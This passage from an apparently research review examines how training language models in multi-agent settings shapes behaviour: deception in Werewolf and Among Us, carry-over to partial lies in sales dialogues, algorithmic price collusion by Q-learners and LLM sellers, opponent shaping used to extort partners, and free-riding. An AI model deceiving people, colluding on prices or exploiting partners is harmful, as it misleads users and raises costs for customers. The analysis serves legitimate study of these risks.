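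The methods diverged later. Whole-team training reached 80 per cent on the trained games but stayed near 47 per cent on the held-out ones. Self-play reached 43 per cent on the held-out games after 40 updates and collapsed at about update 90, when the model began generating text until it hit the length limit. Restarting the run did not help. None of the twelve single-seat runs collapsed this way, which is fairly good evidence that single-seat training is more stable. The evidence that it generalises better is weaker, since the single-seat rerun ended at 38 per cent on the held-out games, below the whole-team result.

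Sarkar and colleagues found that when all the crewmates in a version of Among Us learned at once, they sometimes stopped speaking during discussions. Only the imposter then spoke, and the crewmates voted to eject whoever had spoken. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail if an imposter learned the convention or a new crewmate didn't know it. Freezing one crewmate during training solved the problem, because the others could no longer rely on everyone following the same private rule.

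### Better detection, but no better concealment, against a new opponent

Averages over both sides hide the most important result in He and colleagues' study. They tested the 4B model against Gemma and against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never met in training. These are its win rates on all six games:

| Side and opponent | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement, 180 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting, against Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
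| Detecting, against Qwen3.8 | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Concealing, against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Concealing, against Qwen3.8 | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The detecting side gained about 16 points against both Gemma and Qwen3.8. The concealing side gained more than 22 points against Gemma but nothing against Qwen3.8. He et al. conclude that the learned deception was overfitted to the training opponent.

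This may be because the detecting side can often win a vote whatever its opponents say. It usually has more players, and in the tests the model controlled all of them, so they could win by agreeing on the right suspect. A concealing player succeeds only if opponents misjudge it, so it has to learn what those particular opponents find convincing. Giving the trained detector teammates that run on other models could test this explanation. If the detector's gain came mainly from coordinating with its own copies, the gain should shrink.

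### What the reward changed in their speech

The detecting side learned to coordinate. In the trained games, the share of its votes that went to a concealed opponent rose from 63 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 82 per cent after 180 updates. In the held-out games, it rose from 47 to 64 per cent. Seers in Werewolf more often announced what they had learned, and villagers voted unanimously in 64 per cent of rounds, up from 35 per cent.

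Some of this coordination was crude. In one game, the Seer named two suspects, and the three other villagers repeated most of the speech word for word. All four then voted out a werewolf. Across both sides, near-verbatim copies rose from 19 to 43 per cent of speeches. A reward for winning does not penalise copying if it gets everyone to vote the same way.

He and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label the concealing side's speeches without knowing which version of the model had produced them or who had won. The labels show a change in the kind of deception:

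| Share of concealing side's speeches | Untrained | Supervised | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses a player it knows to be innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| States a fact it knows to be false | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Tells a white lie, such as feigned agreement | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

Other players can check a false statement about a vote or a clue against the record of the game, but they usually can't refute an accusation such as "I think she is a werewolf". He et al. describe a shift towards accusations that players can't refute from the record, as one would expect if agents lost games when their lies were refuted.

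However, the evidence that false statements fell comes only from the five games other than Undercover. In Undercover, the concealing players copied descriptions of the other side's word as if it were their own in half their speeches after 180 updates. A manual check of 16 labels for false accusations and white lies found all of them correct, but He and colleagues did not run a full human evaluation.

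Further training made the concealing side worse at unfamiliar games. Between updates 180 and 240, the overall win rate rose from 81 to 86 per cent on the games used in training but fell from 54 to 45 per cent on the held-out ones. Spies in Resistance need missions to fail, but the share they sabotaged fell from 98 to 60 per cent, and their wins fell from 52 to 27 out of 60 games.

He and colleagues describe the decline as overfitting, which accounts for both the spies letting missions succeed and the model losing some of its competence. Unreadable or invalid actions increased in the held-out games, and one caught Chameleon said it needed to eat some cheese, then guessed its own clue. The spies' behaviour on its own could look like goal misgeneralisation, because concealed players in the trained games win largely by blending in, and a spy that lets a mission succeed blends in very well.

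### Deception outside the games

AI-LieDar places a model in conversations where it has an incentive to hide unwelcome information, such as a known fault in a product it is selling. He and colleagues ran 290 of these dialogues with each version of the 4B model. GPT-6-Luna played the human and judged the answers:

| Version of the model | Truthful | Partial lie | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
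| Supervised | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement, 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| Reinforcement, 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Imitating strong players made the model more truthful, even though the games it imitated involved plenty of deception. Reinforcement fine-tuning then reduced outright falsification by a further 16 points over 240 updates (95 per cent interval 9 to 22). But partial lies, which include concealing information and equivocating, replaced the falsification, so neither reinforcement version differed significantly from the supervised one in how often it told the truth.

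The change resembles the one in the games, where the model also moved away from claims that others could refute. This suggests that a habit learned under one selection pressure carried over to a different task. But the dialogues come from successive versions of one model, so other effects of training may have contributed. After reinforcement fine-tuning, for example, the model took no action on about 4 per cent of its turns, compared with 0.1 per cent before. A model trained only on the detecting side would be a useful control, because if it showed the same shift, practice in concealment could not be the cause.

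### When wins and losses taught little

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, reached a less encouraging conclusion about the same kind of reward. They trained a model in one seat, in varying roles, against fixed language models, and gave it a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise.

In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter version, it ended close to where it began. In Spyfall, it improved only modestly. In Avalon, where good players send teams on missions that evil players try to sabotage, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25 over all of training. The best result was a final reward of 0.63 in Secret Hitler, where elections and policies leave clearer evidence about the teams.

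The Assassin in Avalon was an exception. If the evil team fails to win through the missions, the Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin, a good player with special knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues trained four roles separately, still rewarding only wins, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. It learned to say very little during the missions and to concentrate on the final guess. Because the training method was otherwise the same for all four roles, this is good evidence that a win-or-loss reward works better when one decision largely determines the result.

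### Rewarding players for reading and influencing others

Zhang and colleagues then rewarded narrower skills. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for working out which side each player was on, its accuracy in Avalon rose from 55 to 78 per cent. In Werewolf, its score for identifying the werewolves rose from 0.46 to 0.65, and it also rose in all four repeated runs. Most other models they tried also improved, although the preprint describes the curve for DeepSeek-7B in Avalon as a placeholder for an unfinished run.

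To train models to influence other players, researchers rewarded a player for changing how the others voted. In one experiment, the other players voted on a proposed Avalon team, read the trained model's message and voted again. Comparing the two votes isolates the effect of the message better than the game's final result can. All five models became better at moving the vote in the intended direction.

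In a second experiment, each of the five models played an ally of the werewolf who tries to direct votes at an innocent player. All five improved at this too, but by very different amounts. The reward directly selects for successful deception, so the behaviour is not a by-product of training.

In full games of nine-player Werewolf, combining rewards for reading and influence raised the good side's win rate from about 10 per cent to at least 95 per cent. The good side also won 72 to 96 per cent of games against nine different opponent models, which is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that detection carries over to new opponents. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same test on a trained concealing side.

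Sarkar and colleagues had already combined similar rewards in their version of Among Us, using a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained crewmates to listen by having them predict the imposter after each message, and to speak by paying them for changing what the others believed:

reward for a message = B after the message − B before it

B is the sum of each living crewmate's probability of voting for the real imposter. If three crewmates would vote for the imposter with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 after it, B rises from 0.9 to 1.6 and the speaker receives a reward of 0.7.

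Crewmates trained to listen and rewarded for speaking won twice as often as those trained with reinforcement learning on the game's own rewards. Most of the improvement came from learning to listen, and the reward for speaking added relatively little. A model that had learned to listen already talked about its suspicions without that reward.

The crewmates also made up evidence, often saying whatever was most likely to get the real imposter ejected, whether or not they had seen it. The speaking reward permits this because it depends on whether listeners reach the right conclusion, not on whether the argument is true. Deception can therefore spread among the crewmates, who are supposed to detect it. However, Sarkar and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, and their untrained model also invented details, so training may have built on a tendency the model already had.

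Imposters received the reverse of the speaking reward. They learned to imitate the way crewmates spoke and to accuse someone else, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. After the two sides had trained against each other for several rounds, the crewmates still won 51 to 56 per cent of games.

### Why the results might differ

The models trained by He and colleagues may have learned from wins and losses because they could already play reasonably well. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the 4B model's win rate on the trained games from 33 to 57 per cent before reinforcement learning began, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe no such stage. Jiang and colleagues also needed to start with supervised training. But when Sarkar and colleagues began reinforcement learning from a model that could already identify imposters, it soon lost that ability and voted for everyone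 with equal probability.

He and colleagues also removed some of the luck from the reward by comparing eight attempts at the same starting position, with the same roles and seats, so a model got no credit for being dealt an easy role. Zhang and colleagues compared attempts at "the same or comparable" positions, which may have left more luck in the reward.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in measurement. He and colleagues tested every version of the 4B model on the same 720 starting positions. Zhang and colleagues judged the win-or-loss reward by its average during training, when the mix of roles could vary from step to step, which would make a slow improvement hard to see.

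The success of the combined reward also doesn't show that the win-or-loss reward was the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained every player on one side in the combined-reward runs, but only a single player who changed roles in the win-or-loss runs. The combined reward also gave credit for events such as voting out a werewolf, which is most of what the good side has to do to win.

A direct test would train the same model on one game in four ways, with or without a supervised start and with either a win-or-loss reward or a reward for reading and influencing other players. All four versions would control the same seats, train for the same number of games and face the same test positions. Testing each side separately against several new opponents would also show whether the more informative reward teaches the model to deceive players it didn't train with, or only speeds up learning to fool its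 training partner.

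## Repeated interaction with partners that also learn

In a single prisoner's dilemma, confessing is the better choice whatever the other player does. If the same two players meet again, however, confessing in one round can change how the other player behaves in the next. Training then rewards an action partly for the response it provokes. This can give an agent a reason to retaliate, to cooperate as long as its partner does, or to keep prices high so that a rival will too.

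A partner may follow a fixed rule that responds to past moves, such as confessing whenever the other player has just confessed. Or it may learn, so that its rule changes with experience.

### When cooperation can last

The standard calculation is for players that follow fixed rules. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma indefinitely and both use a grim trigger: they cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. In each round, a player gets R if both cooperate, P if both defect and T for defecting while the other cooperates. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, gives the weight of a payoff one round later, and can also stand for the probability of another round.

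Always cooperating is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

Defecting now brings T once and P from then on:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The two firms in the earlier example each earn 18 a round if both make 3 units. A firm that cheats does best by making 4.5 units, which earns it 20.25 in that round. If both firms then return to the Nash equilibrium, each earns 16 a round. Restraint therefore pays at least as well as cheating only if δ is at least 2.25/4.25, or about 0.53. At δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 180 and cheating 164. At δ = 0.3, restraint is worth 25.7 and cheating 27.1, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters a firm that discounts future profits this heavily.

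With the prison terms used earlier, the threshold is only 1/6. Confessing shortens the sentence by one year, but retaliation then adds five years to the sentence in every later round.

Cooperation is stable when this condition is met, but training may still not produce it. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, and an agent that has never met a retaliating partner has no reason to avoid defecting. Repetition also can't produce cooperation between two players who are rewarded only for beating each other, because they can't both gain from it.

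### Sellers that learned to charge more

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would learn such an arrangement on their own. Two programs acted as sellers and set prices at the same time in each of many rounds. They could not communicate, and were given no information about demand and no instructions to collude.

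Each seller used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates. Each cell holds the estimated long-run value, Q, of charging a price p in a situation s. After every round, the seller updates the cell for the price it has just tried:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation)

In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. Each situation consisted of the two prices from the previous round, so 15 possible prices gave 225 situations and 3,375 cells. The sellers began by choosing prices at random, then gradually chose the price with the highest estimate more often. The experimenters ran 1,000 sessions and treated learning as complete when neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds. This typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds.

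Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit here means profit at the single-round Nash equilibrium. The sellers' average profit gain was 85 per cent. It was 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

Economists usually define collusion as high prices held up by a scheme of rewards and punishments, so high prices alone do not prove it. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked what happened when punishment could not work. Sellers with no memory of past prices, who could not react to a price cut, priced almost competitively. Among sellers with a memory, the profit gain fell as δ fell. At δ = 0.35, which is just below the threshold of about 0.4 for a grim trigger in this market, the gain was 16 per cent. Rounding prices to the 15 available levels could alone produce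 a gain of about 12 per cent.

Both comparisons change more than the possibility of punishment. Removing memory also shrinks the table from 3,375 cells to 15, which makes it much easier to explore, and Calvano and colleagues note that lowering δ also makes estimates update faster.

They then forced one of two trained sellers to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would maximise its immediate profit. The other seller followed its learned strategy throughout, and the first returned to its own in the next round. The rival cut its price in response, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. For example, a rival that had been charging 1.78 cut its price to about 1.54, however large the forced cut had been. The price war made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

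Calvano and colleagues never observed a grim trigger, and they suggest that random exploration is the reason. A seller trying out prices will sooner or later undercut its rival by accident, and a grim trigger would then start a long price war. Exploration during training may therefore favour forgiving strategies.

### Punishment or a missed opportunity

Sellers might also keep prices high because they have not learned that undercutting is profitable. A Q-learner updates only its estimate for the price it has just tried, so an estimate based on a few unlucky trials can remain wrong for a long time. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices even among sellers that had no memory or gave weight only to current profit, and the threat of retaliation could not have kept those sellers from undercutting.

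In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied that the outcome depends on how sellers explore. Asker and colleagues had set every initial estimate too high. A seller that tried a price earned less than it had estimated, so it lowered that estimate and tried another price, until its estimates matched its actual profits. The earlier study by Calvano and colleagues had sellers explore at random instead.

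They compared the two methods in a market where a unit cost 1 to produce and a monopolist would charge 2. Sellers without memory settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, when they explored at random, but settled well above cost when their initial estimates were inflated. Sellers that had memory but gave the future almost no weight also charged high prices only when their initial estimates were inflated. Sellers that had memory, explored at random and valued the future highly earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profit, and they punished a seller that was forced to cut its price. No such punishment supported the high prices of sellers that lacked memory or gave the future little weight.

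The comparison shows that poor exploration can produce high prices without punishment, but it does not show that less exploration always means higher prices. In the 2020 experiments, profit gains tended to be largest when the sellers explored extensively. However, *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites research in which Q-learners with enough random exploration did not collude.

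Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, carried out the most thorough check so far. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the original market, then switched off learning and ran several tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price for one round | The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92% |
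| Force one seller to raise its price for one round | The rival cut its price in 960 pairs |
| Pair each seller with one that uses a grim trigger | 77% of sellers undercut it within four rounds |
| Pair sellers from different training runs | Prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from competitive to monopoly level |
| Calculate each seller's most profitable strategy against its partner | It would earn 17.5% more on average |

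Punishing a rival for raising its price looks odd, since the rise helps the other seller. Epivent and Lambin had reported this reaction earlier. Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that even a grim trigger strategy punishes any departure from the agreed price, but they conceded that it was puzzling for agents to learn this by trial and error. This test alone therefore cannot settle the matter.

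The recovery of prices is also weaker evidence of a punishment scheme than it appears. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 possible situations led back to the same prices or price cycle. Calvano and colleagues had found this pattern in 92 per cent of their sessions and took it to mean that the sellers reliably resumed cooperation. But a pair that always ends up at the same prices or cycle will return to them after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that even pairs with random tables returned to their previous prices 70 per cent of the time, though they took 14 rounds on average instead of 5.

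Calvano and colleagues gave another argument that the sellers were punishing price cuts. After a small forced cut, both sellers went on to charge even less, which would be strange if prices were simply drifting back to a resting point. The argument is weaker when a seller's strategy is a lookup table, because neighbouring cells can contain very different prices, so prices may pass through low values by accident on the way back.

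The strongest evidence against deterrence comes from calculating each seller's best strategy. A one-round price cut was unprofitable, but a seller that planned for its partner's reaction could usually earn more. Both sellers were already playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs, whereas Calvano and colleagues had found a Nash equilibrium in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier study checked only single price changes, not whole plans. Training may also account for some of the difference. In five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule, the available gain averaged 10.4 per cent, although five pairs are too few for a reliable estimate.

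Retaliation in this market thus seems to deter the simplest form of cheating but not the most profitable one. The sellers also had not learned a way of punishing that would work on any partner. When Calvano and colleagues re-matched trained sellers and let them continue learning, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

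Mathematical work also suggests that algorithms can sustain high prices in repeated pricing through more than one mechanism. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learners keep prices high without punishment, and others under which they behave like grim triggers. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) disputes the common view that any seller reaching high prices without threats must be using a poor algorithm.

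### Pricing by language models

Q-learners need so many rounds that a firm could hardly train them in a live market, but language models can start pricing from written instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language-model sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions considerably affected those prices, and a wish to avoid price wars contributed to the high prices. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues claim to be the first to study this experimentally.

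Those sellers adapted only by reading their own price history within a session, so the results show a disposition the models already had, not an effect of selection in the market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines markets where sellers run on different language models, again with instructions to maximise profit. This variety matters because real firms choose different models, instructions and data, while earlier experiments mostly used identical or nearly identical sellers (Keppo, Li and colleagues, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, 2026).

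In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) added prompt optimisation. Two sellers, both running on GPT-5.2, competed for 30 rounds in each of four simulated markets. Each saw the other's past prices but not its costs or profits. A language model then studied the records and rewrote the strategic advice given to both sellers. Tian repeated this three times and tested the final advice in four new markets.

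The sellers already charged more than the competitive price before receiving any advice. Optimisation did not significantly change their total profit, but it brought each seller's profit closer to what that seller would earn under monopoly pricing (p = 0.03, comparing the original and final rounds). Tian describes this as better coordination and reports that prices also became steadier. But the tests covered several rounds and two measures, and Tian does not mention a correction for multiple comparisons.

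Some of the evolved advice would help sellers raise prices together. The advice in the second version was to "ratchet" a seller's price upwards when its competitor's prices rose, while keeping a stable gap between the two prices. The advice in the final version was more competitive. It was to charge clearly less than the market leader, which would start a price war if both sellers followed it too eagerly.

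The design also makes it hard to attribute the coordination to competition between sellers. Both sellers received the same advice, and the optimiser's task was to raise their combined profit. It therefore worked like a manager who owns both firms and earns most by keeping prices high. A better test of competition would give each seller its own optimiser, rewarded only for that seller's profit. If the advice still converged on restraint, this would be much better evidence that repeated competition can select for collusion. A neutral condition with random rewriting would also help.

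### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to stations' margins (price minus cost). They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour of the kind it would produce. Most of these changes occurred around 2017.

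Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins. For example, a station might adopt it because it expects local demand to rise. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted individual stations' adoption from adoption at the level of their brand's headquarters. This approach works if headquarters' decisions affect a station's margin only through the software.

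The published study finds that adoption increased margins. In Assad and colleagues' draft of December 2020, margins rose only at stations with local competitors and, where two stations shared a market, only if both had adopted. A working-paper version put that increase at 28 per cent.

If the software had merely helped stations to predict demand, a station without competitors should have benefited too. The pattern therefore suggests that the software weakened competition, but several mechanisms could have produced it:

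- sellers may have learned to punish price cuts
- their software may have stopped exploring before it discovered that undercutting paid
- stations may have followed fixed rules that matched a competitor's price, without any learning
- a shared software supplier may have coordinated its customers' prices, a possibility that Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*

Price records cannot separate these explanations because they do not show how a station would have responded to a price cut that never happened. The laboratory tests measure that response. Firms also rarely disclose how their software works. Calvano and colleagues made the same point in 2023 about field studies of pricing algorithms in general. In 2020 they had suggested that competition authorities obtain a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulation of the firm's market.

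### Learning that anticipates a partner's learning

The pricing sellers treated their rivals as part of the environment. An agent can also consider how its behaviour will change what a partner learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. An early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), accounts for the partner's next training step when computing the agent's own.

Let θ₁ be the agent's parameters, θ₂ its partner's, and V₁ and V₂ their expected rewards. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase

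V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

as though θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead changes θ₁ to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × (the gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂)

Here η is the size of the partner's learning step. The gradient of V₂ gives the change in θ₂ that would most increase the partner's reward. This gradient depends on how the agent behaves, so the agent can push the partner's learning in a useful direction by changing θ₁.

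A small example shows why this can favour reciprocity. Suppose a player who helps loses 1 point and the other player gains 3. The agent returns a fraction r of the favours it receives, and future points count as much as present ones. An ordinary update reduces r, because the agent loses a point with each returned favour and the update does not account for any effect on the partner. But the partner gains 3r − 1 each time it helps, so if r is above one-third, its own training makes it help more often. The agent gains 3 − r from each favour it receives, so it can benefit from returning enough favours to keep the partner learning to help.

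| Fraction of favours returned | Partner's gain per favour | Agent's gain per favour | What the partner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 2.7 | To stop helping |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 | To help more |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | To help more |

The middle row shows extortion, which here means making cooperation just worthwhile for the partner while keeping most of the benefit. Anticipating a partner's learning doesn't make an agent fair, because as long as the partner simply follows its own reward, the agent does better by returning 40 per cent of favours than by returning all of them.

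*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports such exploitation by language models, called shapers, that were trained to influence how another model learned. Shapers exploited their opponents in every game in this test, whatever the opponent's initial strategy. They averaged 3.97 points a round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and 0.98 in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which an opponent that chooses at random cannot be exploited. In the prisoner's dilemma, shapers reduced their own cooperation faster if the opponent had cooperated from the start. If the opponent began by defecting, the shaper had to encourage it for longer before exploiting it.

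These opponents learned but did not shape in return. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) tested what happens when both sides can, and when agents don't have LOLA's built-in model of their partner's training. The experimenters separated the process into steps:

1. They trained an agent against a varied pool of simple opponents. Since no single strategy suited them all, it learned to work out from the moves within an episode which opponent it faced and to respond accordingly. This is in-context learning, which changes behaviour without changing parameters.
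2. They trained a new agent against one that adapted in this way. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adjusts to whatever it meets can be led into accepting a poor deal.
3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

Agents that trained from the start against a mixture of simple opponents and other learners also ended up cooperating. The simple opponents kept the agents adaptable, which left them open to pressure from each other. A second training algorithm produced similar results.

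The separate steps are better evidence about the mechanism than the final cooperation alone, because they show that adaptable agents can be extorted and that two extorting agents can move each other towards cooperation. But the experimenters chose the pool of opponents and the order of training in those steps. If some agents in a population adapt much faster than others, the population might stay at the second step, with the slower agents extorting the faster ones.

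Extortion is therefore most likely when one agent can influence how another adapts and the other follows its immediate reward. Cooperation becomes more likely when both agents adapt, both can withhold cooperation, and both have enough future rounds to gain from it. The game must also let both agents gain. Matching pennies doesn't, so a shaper can only exploit its opponent there. Even when a joint gain is possible, agents may not cooperate, as the opportunism of Piche and colleagues' models showed.

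Cooperation between agents can harm others. Two sellers could use the same mutual pressure to teach each other to keep prices high, so their customers would pay more.

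## Shared rewards and selection among groups and copies

Each of the pricing sellers earned only its own profit, so only its rival's possible response could lead it to show restraint. A developer who wants agents to cooperate can instead give the whole team a single reward, or copy and discard whole teams rather than individual agents.

A shared reward removes the gain from harming a teammate. In the earlier example, an act lowered the agent's score by 1 point and its rival's by 3, which raised the agent's relative reward by 2. If both agents instead receive the total of their scores, the same act lowers each agent's reward by 4, so training discourages it more strongly than if each received only its own score. But a shared reward doesn't ensure that every agent works, because an agent that leaves the work to a teammate receives the same reward as the teammate. Economists call this behaviour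 free-riding.

### When a teammate will do the work anyway

Sharing a reward does not by itself favour idleness. If a partner always solves the problem, every answer the agent samples earns the same reward, so GRPO pushes the agent neither to help nor to stop helping.

A small private penalty is enough to break the tie. Suppose a length penalty reduces the rewards of four sampled answers to 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. Their standard deviation is about 0.011, and dividing by it gives the shortest answer an advantage of about 1.3 and the longest about −1.3. A penalty ten times as large would produce the same advantages. A penalty of any size therefore dominates the training signal whenever the agent's help makes no difference. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real-world systems charge for tokens or limit their use, so such penalties are common.

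An experimenter cannot tell from the team's score which agents contributed to it, but can find out by removing one agent at a time and measuring how far the score falls. The experimenter would also be able to use this test to detect pointless delegation, in which an agent passes a task on without adding anything.

Silence or copying alone is weak evidence of free-riding. The silent crewmates in Sarkar and colleagues' study helped their own side, as did the villagers who repeated the Seer's speech in He and colleagues' Werewolf games. But copying would hurt a team in which each member held a different clue.

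### How likely a partner must be to help

Whether an agent contributes also depends on what it expects its partner to do. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) analysed this with a simple game before training language models to solve problems together. Two agents work on a question for two turns. In the first turn, each can offer a partial idea to collaborate and earn R_col, or work independently and earn a higher reward, R_ind. If there is enough collaboration, both agents earn R_syn in the second turn. Otherwise they can work independently again.

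If the partner collaborates with probability p, the agent does best to collaborate when

(R_syn − R_ind) × p ≥ R_ind − R_col

The left side is the expected gain in the second turn, and the right side is the loss in the first. With R_syn = 1, R_ind = 0.6 and R_col = 0.3, the condition becomes 0.4p ≥ 0.3, so p must be at least 0.75.

Park and colleagues state this condition for a question that needs only one collaborative act, but it fits a question on which both agents must collaborate. If one contribution is enough, p becomes 1 − p. The agent's total rewards over the two turns show the difference:

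| Contributions needed | Agent's choice | Partner collaborates | Partner works independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Collaborate | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Both | Work independently | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| One | Collaborate | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| One | Work independently | 1.6 | 1.2 |

When both contributions are necessary, an agent loses by collaborating alone, so it has reason to collaborate only if it trusts its partner. When one contribution is enough, a reliable partner gives the agent a reason to free-ride, and the agent should collaborate only if the probability p that its partner collaborates is at most 0.25. If both agents collaborate with probability 0.25, neither does so in 56 per cent of games.

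In longer versions of the game, with 10 or 20 turns, Park and colleagues paired a learning agent with a partner that collaborated at a fixed rate of 50, 60 or 70 per cent. The agent tended to avoid collaboration. Collaboration was much more common in the equilibrium they then calculated for two agents that adapt to each other.

They conclude that agents need to train together, but the comparison changes both how often the partner collaborates and whether the partner responds to the agent. A fixed partner that collaborated 90 per cent of the time would help separate these effects. Joint training also doesn't guarantee collaboration. In the example above, if both contributions are necessary and both agents work independently, neither gains if it alone switches to collaborating.

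For the language models themselves, Park and colleagues used a reward that was only partly shared. A separate model, the verifier, estimates the probability that each answer is correct. With two turns and no discounting, one version of the reward for an agent's first answer is

½ × (score of that answer) + ½ × (average score of all agents' second answers)

The second answer earns only its own score. An agent that contributes nothing in the first turn therefore loses part of its reward, but it can still copy a teammate's solution in the second. Park and colleagues report that training the models together improved their results, including on unfamiliar kinds of task, while training one model alone did not produce effective collaboration. The higher scores are good evidence that joint training helped the team, but some members may still have been free-riding.

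### Evolved robots and relatedness

Earlier evolutionary experiments with robots tested what happens when selection acts on groups or when group members are copies of one another. Typically, a simple neural network controlled each robot, and the experimenters copied the more successful networks with random mutations. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) reports that cooperation and even altruism evolved within a few hundred generations.

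In a 2007 experiment, Floreano and colleagues placed small colonies of robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* reports that the robots could not tell the sources apart and that colonies able to communicate visually performed significantly better. A robot's light could help others find the food, but it could also attract competitors.

The experimenters varied whether the robots in a colony were genetically related, and whether selection picked the best individuals or the best colonies. Communication evolved readily among related robots and under selection between colonies. When selection picked the best individuals among unrelated robots, misleading signals evolved and the colonies did worse. The task was the same throughout, so the experiment is unusually direct evidence that the unit of selection can determine whether signals become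 honest or deceptive.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied robots that competed for food. At first the robots emitted light at random, but light still built up near the food because successful robots gathered there. Other robots learned to follow it. Selection then favoured robots that emitted less light near food, even though the robots could not plan to conceal anything. They never stopped emitting light there completely, because the pressure to hide it weakened as the light revealed less.

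*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an experiment in which Waibel, Floreano and Keller tested how far relatedness could lead robots to make sacrifices. The robots pushed tokens to a nest. One robot could move a small token, but a large one needed several. When both kinds were available, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, which was best for their own scores. Related robots evolved to help with the large ones at their own expense.

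The result matched Hamilton's rule, under which altruism evolves when

r × b > c

Here c is what the helper loses, b is what the recipient gains and r is their relatedness. If a robot loses 1 by giving another robot 3, that behaviour spreads if r is above one-third. Identical copies have an r of 1, so selection among them can favour any help that gives the recipient more than the helper loses.

Copies of a language model will not necessarily learn to help each other in ordinary self-play. In evolution, a benefit to a relative counts automatically because the relative passes on the same trait. A standard reinforcement-learning update leaves out the other copy's reward, so the developer has to include it or select copies by their joint results.

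Relatedness can come from shared information as well as shared genes. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* describes robots that lowered their own chances of survival to help robots they shared information with. Agents that exchange prompts could face a similar selection pressure to help each other, even if they run on different models.

### Evolving what an agent finds rewarding

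In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train agents on two games in which individual incentives conflicted with the good of the group. In one, apples grew only if somebody spent time cleaning a river. Each agent could also have a small neural network, shaped by evolution, that gave it an extra, intrinsic reward based on how all the players were doing.

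Intrinsic rewards, which let agents care about others, helped little when agents were matched at random and selected individually. Assortative matching, which put cooperative agents together, did not help agents without intrinsic rewards. Combining the two produced much more cooperation. The tests therefore separate the effect of intrinsic rewards from the effect of meeting cooperative partners.

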